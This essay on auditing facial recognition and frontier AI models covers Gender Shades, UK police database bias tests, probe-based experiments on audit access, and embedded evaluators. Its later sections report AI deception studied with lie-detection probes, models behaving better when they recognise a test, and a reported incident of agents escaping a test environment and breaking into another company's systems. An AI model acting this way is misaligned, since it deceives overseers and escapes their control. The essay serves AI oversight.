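Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender, the only task auditors had publicly tested them on. Their gaps on age were about 29 points. All three products estimated age worst for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that are audited.

The numbers fit that explanation but do not establish it. Microsoft got one gender label in 1,600 wrong, so its gender gap could not have exceeded 0.25 points. Age is harder to classify. Microsoft was right 74% of the time and Amazon 58%, which leaves room for a large gap. Clarifai's gap was wider on gender than on age, so gender classification does not by itself produce small gaps. But Clarifai is a single, smaller company, and nobody had measured any of the three on age before 2018, so their age gaps might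 already have been shrinking.

The sample also had only 20 people in each group. A classifier that consistently misread four of the 20 darker-skinned women would have a 20% error rate on that group. The groups differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned men 41, which may explain some of the gap in age estimates. A product can also have a small gap between groups and still be inaccurate. Clarifai's gap on smiles was three points, but it was right only 56% of the time on a set of photographs in which half showed a smile.

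The 2018 retest left open whether the vendors had merely fitted their classifiers to portraits of politicians. CelebSET helps answer that question. Microsoft and Amazon also did well on its photographs of celebrities, so the improvement was not confined to the first benchmark. Celebrities are not an ideal check, however, because the photographs came from a public collection that any vendor could have trained on, and Microsoft had released a dataset covering 100,000 celebrities. Raji and colleagues expected vendors to overfit to CelebSET too, until it became useless as a test.

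The audits also covered a narrow range of people. CelebSET had no children, and its two gender labels left out anyone who fits neither. In 2018, face-checking software locked some transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. Comparing darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women would not reveal this failure.

Error rates don't reflect some design choices. A product that identifies celebrities can only name people on its built-in list. Among the names whose ethnicity the auditors could find, 74.5% of Clarifai's celebrities were white, compared with 37.3% of Microsoft's. Amazon did not publish its list. Raji and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company collects data, tests its products and documents them. They cite studies of tax auditing in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their tax after auditors checked their procedures as well as their submitted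 accounts.

The best defence of a narrow audit is that it gets results. Raji and colleagues accept that a limited target concentrates pressure on the most serious risk. A test of everything at once might have given newspapers nothing to report and engineers no obvious place to start. But with narrow audits, someone has to keep running new ones to cover other tasks and groups.

### Products that became harder to test

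Repeat audits soon became harder. In September 2019, 19 months after *Gender Shades* named it, IBM removed facial recognition from its public API. After the 2018 retest included Kairos, the company put its services behind what Raji and colleagues call an expensive paywall.

Timing is the main evidence that the audits caused either change. IBM gave up general-purpose face software the following June, so it may already have been leaving a business that earned it little. Whatever the motive, an outside researcher could no longer open an account and repeat the test.

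Withdrawing a flawed product, as IBM did, is defensible because it stops new developers from building on it. An auditor who has shown that a product fails also has little reason to object when its maker withdraws it. Raji and colleagues partly agree, but they worry that business customers may keep using the software under private contracts after it has disappeared from public view. Raising the price is harder to defend, because it shuts out researchers while leaving the product on sale to anyone who can afford it.

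Microsoft later made customers apply to use its facial recognition, which screens out some abusive uses but also lets the company decide who may test it. Washington State's law addresses this problem by requiring companies that supply public agencies to offer an API for independent tests, but it does not cover companies with only private customers.

### A million faces from Flickr

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of a million Flickr photographs meant to address the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* had exposed. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this use and, as Raji and colleagues point out, neither had the photographers. In 2020 Illinois residents used the state's biometric privacy law to sue IBM, and also Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained copies.

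Raji and colleagues also describe a more troubling attempt than IBM's, in which a startup made a deal with the government of Zimbabwe for images of millions of citizens' faces, drawn from street cameras, transport security and a national database. The deal could plausibly have improved accuracy for Black faces, but the citizens had no say in it and no assurance of any benefit.

Even a careful auditor puts more of this burden on the groups that earlier datasets neglected. CelebSET took equal numbers of Black and white celebrities from a collection with 338,896 photographs of white people and 29,613 of Black people, so a photograph of a Black person was about 11 times as likely to end up in the benchmark. Raji and colleagues say twice as likely, which does not fit their own counts. They did not ask the celebrities for consent because they had no practical way to reach them.

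Auditors can ask people for consent, though, if they have money and accept a smaller sample. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, did so for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a test of police software. It used photographs of 401 people who had given informed consent, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. Only 60 were Black women, compared with 271 darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. To make a realistic gallery to search, the laboratory still needed about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police.

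### Objections to software that works

Many critics would still object to a vendor's product even if the vendor closed every error gap using photographs from willing volunteers. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate. For critics of police use who fear that officers will identify everyone at a demonstration, a more accurate system is worse.

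Raji and colleagues make a similar case about gender classification. A correct label can still reinforce a stereotype, as when a billboard shows cosmetics to every woman who walks past, and software with only two categories has no correct label for some people. They warn that auditing a harmful task can make it seem normal. An auditor who publishes an error gap implies that the gap is the problem with the product. Once the vendor closes the gap, it can present the product as fair, and critics who objected to the task itself must argue against a product that has passed its audit.

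Events in Britain give this worry some support. After tests found bias in the software that searches the national police database, the government bought a new algorithm and said it had no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a new law, which include safeguards, an independent body with powers to enforce standards, and "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". The government might have wanted to expand police use even if no one had tested for bias, but the replacement algorithm makes expansion easier to defend.

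Defenders of the audits argue that measured error rates persuaded people whom arguments about surveillance had not. Microsoft cited error rates when it supported Washington's testing clause, and two years of published figures helped make facial recognition the product that companies gave up in June 2020. This argument is stronger for vendors than for cities, since San Francisco's ban came out of a campaign about privacy. Closing the accuracy gap also did not protect gender classification permanently. Microsoft retired its classifier in 2022 for reasons that would apply equally to a perfectly accurate one.

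Gikay (2026), an academic responding to the British government's consultation, objects to banning police use of the technology. Gikay argues that if police had never been allowed to use it, nobody would have the evidence needed to regulate it well, and the Metropolitan Police would not have arrested more than 900 wanted people with it in one year. The argument holds for some evidence, such as how officers treat a possible match, which can only be learned by watching them at work. Measuring error rates does not require this, since the National Physical Laboratory did so with volunteers and stored photographs.

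### Clearview AI and the Detroit arrests

Buolamwini and Gebru could test whatever a developer could buy online, but Clearview AI sold to police forces and did not offer its search to ordinary developers. By January 2020, when the *New York Times* brought it to wide attention, the company had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites, and a customer could search them all for a stranger's face. None of the outside audits of 2018 and 2019 covered it. Clearview submitted an algorithm to NIST in 2021 and did well, but the result did not address the main complaint against the company, which was that it had taken people's pictures without asking.

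Auditors also could not see what happened after police ran a face recognition search. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had matched a poor still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. The software came from DataWorks Plus, a contractor that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. In February 2023, again after a face recognition search, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

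Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which officers used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule about line-ups addresses a problem that no benchmark measures. A search picks out the faces in a large gallery that most resemble the suspect. If the suspect is not in the gallery, the top result is an innocent person who looks like him, and a witness who picks that person out of a line-up may only be confirming the resemblance. Officers can then count the same weak evidence twice. A more accurate algorithm would return fewer such people, but those it returned would probably resemble the suspect more closely.

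No one can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many mistaken arrests never became public. These cases came to light because the people arrested had lawyers or found reporters. NIST had tested algorithms from both of DataWorks Plus's suppliers, so the government was able to test companies that outsiders could not. But NIST tested only the algorithms, and both arrests also depended on what the police did with the results.

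### Searching Britain's police database

The fullest recent evidence on a police system in use comes from Britain. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, British police forces mainly use software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. Neither *Gender Shades* nor the retest covered any of these companies.

Police across the country use a Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database, which has about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm and published the results on 4 December 2025.

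With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, where any result above the threshold is a false match. For each group, the table gives the percentage of searches that found the right person and the percentage that returned at least one false match.

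| Threshold | Right person found | White people | Asian people | Black people | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 3.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 14.9 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for white women. At 0.70 they were only about five times as common, but the gap between the two rates was 57 percentage points, up from about 10. Anyone who judged the settings by the ratio alone would prefer 0.70, even though every group fared far worse at that setting. The rate also varied by age. At 0.80 it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

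The hundredfold figure is uncertain because so few white people had any false matches. The rate for white subjects equals its standard error, as one would expect if a single person out of 168 accounted for all the false matches. The rate for Black women is more reliable, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%.

The Security Industry Association responded to NIST's 2019 study by arguing that error rates can differ between groups by a large ratio even when all the rates are tiny. It noted that only four of the 116 search algorithms tested on American arrest photographs had a false match rate above 1% for any group. This is a fair point about those algorithms at NIST's settings, but it does not apply to a system that returns a false match in one in ten searches for Black women.

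Whether the police database does so depends on its threshold, which the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose. According to the Home Office's summary, the algorithm finds people who are in the database over 99% of the time at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's figures, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

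That drop is much steeper than the laboratory's results suggest, since even at 0.90 the algorithm still found 92% of the people who were in the gallery. Most of the lost leads may have been wrong, in which case the police gave up little of value. But real crime-scene pictures may also be so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that true matches scored poorly too, in which case the police lost useful leads. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

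The public heard about all this late. A minister said in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) that the Home Office received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024. The findings were published 21 months later. *Gender Shades*, by comparison, gave vendors seven weeks before publishing its results. The data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the Home Office and police bodies but learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

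A vendor can improve its software years before the improvement reaches the people the old version misjudges. In 2019 Buolamwini asked how many of Amazon's customers had moved to its improved version. A newer version of Cognitec's software might have helped the police, who were running version 5.5 while the company was selling 5.9 by 2025. Cognitec's results in NIST's demographic tests had improved between 2018 and 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which also reported the version numbers.

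The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigator must look at every possible match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody had counted the people questioned by mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

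The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the system. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* coverage. In a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found blurred search photographs, and custody pictures that forces should have deleted. The Home Office had offered human review as a safeguard before anyone checked how well it worked, though it probably catches many errors.

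### Who gets searched

A false match directly harms the person whose custody picture comes up, not the person in the searched photograph. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group, so the choice of whom to search for affects who comes under suspicion. The National Physical Laboratory found that this choice can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches when each group had the same number of searches and the threshold was 0.70. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match national arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, still far above their share of those arrests, which is about 1%. Asian men would make up 27% of the false matches but account for 7% of the arrests, while white men would make up 29% of the false matches and account for 69% of the arrests.

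Officers' choices about whom to scan can produce a disparity that equal error rates would not remove. South Wales Police use NEC's software on smartphones to check people they stop. In 2025 ethnic minority people were 24% of those officers chose to scan, against about 7% of the area's population and 11% of its arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), again summarising the *Guardian*. The numbers are small, at 271 people in the year, and the force says it is reviewing its approach.

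### What a good test result can justify

Vendors and governments have often treated a good test result as permission to sell or use the technology. In 2019, Clearview advertised that a panel had applied the ACLU's method to its product by searching for 834 American legislators, and had found it 100% accurate. The ACLU, which had designed its test to expose a danger, rejected the comparison.

The Home Office says its replacement algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm already had such a setting for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory did not find the differences between groups significant, but police had rejected a higher threshold because it produced too few leads. Before relying on the new algorithm, one would want to know how many true matches it finds at its fair setting on the kind of pictures police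 have, and whether forces will keep using that setting.

Acting on a bad result requires fewer assumptions than acting on a good one. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. They did not need to know how the system would perform in every other setting. Raji and colleagues describe their own CelebSET as "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over", and hold that failing such an audit can be grounds to delay or stop a deployment, but passing it can never be enough to justify one.

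## What access auditors of frontier models need

Customer accounts were enough for *Gender Shades* because the failure showed up in the products' answers, which Buolamwini and Gebru could check against their own labels. The failure was also common enough to find with a few hundred photographs.

Auditors can still answer some questions about frontier models with only a customer account. For example, they can ask a chatbot to assess the same job application under names typical of different ethnic groups, then compare the replies. A customer account is much less useful for finding out whether a model will deceive its users or break into another company's computers, partly because such behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model acts against its instructions in one task out of 10,000. An auditor who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000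 ≈ 0.90. The auditor would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Varying access, data and compute

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and developers usually resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) measured how much access helps an auditor and how far other resources can replace it.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to answer one audit question from information about a target model. They then varied three things:

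- **Access** began with the model's answer alone. The next level added its raw score, and further levels added the activations of its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries the auditor could make.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, counted in adjustable parameters.

For each combination of query count and access level, the researchers ran the experiment 64 times with different random choices and measured how well the probe did. They could then find combinations that gave equally good audits. If many queries with little access work as well as few queries with deep access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

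### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

In one task the probe had to estimate a fairness gap:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

This differs from the error gap in *Gender Shades*, which compares mistakes, but an auditor can calculate either from the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap during training so that its size varied widely among them. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with their answers.

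Extra data and compute improved the estimates most. On a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sampling theory leads to much the same conclusion. If an auditor asks n yes-or-no questions, half of them about each group, and compares the averages, the standard error is at most 1/√n, whatever the auditor knows about the model's internals. That is 0.5 with four questions and 0.1 with a hundred. White-box access would therefore have made the figures in *Gender Shades* only slightly more precise.

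In another task, the developer cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input that the model classified the other way with similar confidence. The probe had to distinguish substituted responses from genuine ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

The metric for this task is AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1. The probe gives each response a suspicion score, and AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one bad and one honest response, in which the bad response scores higher. If two bad responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the bad response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

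When the probe had access only to the model's predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of data or compute, because a bare yes or no is equally plausible for either input. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little gain.

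A real auditor can use a defence the experiment left out and buy an account under another name to compare the answers. The face analysis vendors did not know who was testing them in 2017, so they had no obvious chance to treat the auditors differently. An evaluator who works with a developer's permission gives up that protection. Access to the model's internals partly replaces it, but the developer supplies those too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking several layers of activations is harder than changing one answer, though catching the fake takes a sophisticated probe and many samples.

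### Detecting lies

For their last task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

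The table gives the average AUROC. The top left figure is the one implied by the reported gain from extra data.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one missing hidden layer. The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model for which more data could replace hidden layers.

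These results came from lies of the kind the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested it on three unfamiliar kinds, in which a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse. The probe had probably learned signs of being told to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

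A lie detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the auditor picks a threshold that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Only about one in 57 flagged replies would be a lie.

The experiments show which resource matters for which question better than they show how much an auditor of a frontier model needs. The classifiers in the fairness and substitution tasks had fewer than 1,000 parameters each, and the largest probes were over 100 times the size of the models they examined, which nobody will attempt with a frontier model. The four language models were much larger, but the lies came from a benchmark. "Compute" also excluded running the model through long tasks, which can be a large part of the expense of testing an AI agent. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training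 data or company records, which make up much of what auditors now ask for.

### The case against black-box audits

In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside auditors of leading models mainly sent prompts and read the replies. With white-box access, they argued, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push a model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent had only been suppressed. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

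Evidence since then has mostly supported them, though the size of the benefit varies. In a 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. In another study they cite, deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a further problem that white-box access to a finished model would not solve. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the version saved shortly before release. Developers use models internally long before that, and a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company, for example by interfering with the training of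 its successor. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning, neither of which an auditor can learn from the weights.

Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A language model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas there was no sign that a gender classifier treated an auditor's photograph differently from a customer's. In that case, records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which only the company has, are better evidence than another test.

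Apollo has a stake in this conclusion, since it was preparing to work as an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. Its points about internal use and company procedures are still hard to dispute, because they concern facts that a customer cannot observe.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

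| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; can speak mainly about one system | The most that current audits achieved |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
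| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company large enough to affect the result | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information may include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. How much an auditor should see depends on the audit's scope and the level it aims for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models, because a sound test of one part can be misleading about the whole. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a developer may change a model within days.

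*Gender Shades* does not fit on this scale, although it hardly relied on the vendors. The AALs are suited to claims that outsiders cannot test themselves, such as a developer's statement that its monitoring would catch a model trying to escape. Several of the AAL paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now assess frontier developers, so they have a professional stake in deeper access. The scale still makes it harder for a company to describe a brief look at one model as a full audit.

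### Six days at OpenAI

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

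That was far more than a customer could have seen. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But the investigators could not put the model back into a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it acted differently. Without such experiments, it is hard to tell what in the model or its surroundings led to the break-in. The agreed questions also left less room to follow an unexpected lead.

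METR had published a note on 28 July about what outside investigators should ask after an incident of this kind and what access they might need. No such access was in place when the incident happened, so investigators had to negotiate the terms with the company under investigation.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the breach became public, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to staff, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

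For METR's review of a 2025 risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers with this access can test the company's argument, but they depend on the company to tell them which documents exist.

The newer arrangement goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Of the arrangements described here, this is probably the closest to AAL-2.

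OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems; some researchers |
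| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

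Some of this access is deep. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Transluce can run some of its own tests and read raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out an answer. Goodfire's work is less clearly auditing, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The main restriction is that OpenAI sets the limits on auditors' access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can request more access during the audit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which will let readers judge the limits of its report and gives OpenAI some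 reason to avoid refusals that would look bad.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Access to staff matters because they often know about problems missing from the official documents, and they are less likely to raise them if the company has to hear about the conversation first.

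OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of standards. A short pilot is a reasonable way to begin without them, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access for early 2027. But Mowshowitz is right that the current terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

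### Trade secrets and theft

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic writes that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about trade secrets in evaluators' findings. A face analysis vendor took a much smaller risk in 2017, because the auditors saw only what any customer could. Even API access to a language model carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which people used such access to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a rival model on its answers.

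Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 they stole an API key for public models from METR and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Stealing a frontier model's weights would do far more damage, because the developer could not get the copy back. Testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new practices for third-party evaluators, which the company developed after two incidents that it blamed partly on its own operational security.

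Much of the theft risk is manageable. Evaluators who work on site and on the company's machines, as the METR team does at Anthropic, do not need to take away a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share. They point out that companies already open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers, and their systems to hired security testers.

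Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an evaluator who has learned how a company trains its models cannot unlearn it. The lie detection results suggest one compromise. Since most of the benefit came from a single hidden layer, a developer could provide that layer's activations through an interface and keep the weights private. This would have worked fairly well for three of the four language models, but less well for Mistral. It would not help an auditor who needs to know how the company responds to warnings.

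### Access and evidence

Even an evaluator with excellent access can learn little. Evaluators also need expertise in the systems they assess, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said in October 2026, according to EconoTimes, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also said that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of its harness, the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one.

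METR's work at Anthropic shows that inside information can be ambiguous too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR still learned more than it would have with less access.

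Other researchers also find it hard to check an embedded evaluator's work. In 2017 anyone with the photographs and a developer account could repeat *Gender Shades*, but Solaiman has noted that reproducing a test of a frontier model may require its weights. If only six people outside Anthropic can see the relevant records, the public has to trust their judgement, and a mistake may go unnoticed. Goyal and colleagues describe a range with a few embedded evaluators who have deep access at one end, and many outside auditors who have less access but more independence at the other. The company cannot choose the outside auditors, and they can catch different failures, so embedded evaluation is a poor reason to neglect them. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

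### Legal risks for uninvited auditors

Auditors whom the developer hasn't invited still depend on customer accounts, if the developer sells access at all. IBM and Kairos showed how easily a company can cut off this access. Developers' terms of service can also forbid the tests a safety auditor most needs to run. To learn whether a model will help someone build a weapon, the auditor has to ask it for that help, and the request looks the same as one from a criminal.

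In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these rules discouraged good-faith research, because some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Suspension is the more immediate danger, because a company can suspend an account without going to court, and doing so ends the test at once.

Auditors in the United States face less criminal risk than they did when *Gender Shades* was published. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and for years researchers did not know whether breaking a website's terms counted. In 2020 a federal court held that breaking such terms alone was not a crime under the Act, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.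 In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy covers research into security flaws, which may not include bias or deception, and it does not prevent a company from suing for breach of contract.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against public-interest researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to both policymakers and developers. Their proposal would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want victims to have someone to hold liable if a test causes harm.

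The hard part is deciding who counts as a good-faith researcher. A developer that decides this itself can turn away its critics, as Microsoft could once it made customers apply to use its facial recognition. But if it accepts anyone's word, it will end up protecting people who want to misuse the model. An independent body could review applications, though this would take time and money. Researchers who apply in advance may also lose the anonymity that makes it harder for a developer to give auditors special treatment.

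## Who decides what an audit may publish

Buolamwini and Gebru agreed only to the terms every customer accepted, so they could publish everything they saw, which was a label for each photograph and, from IBM, a confidence score. Embedded evaluators may see unreleased models, training records and internal forecasts. In exchange, they sign a contract about what they may publish. The contract usually gives the developer a redaction right, the power to remove information from the published report. Some contracts also let the developer edit, delay or block the report.

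### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them said two precautions were under discussion: company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and nobody could be embedded at two developers at once.

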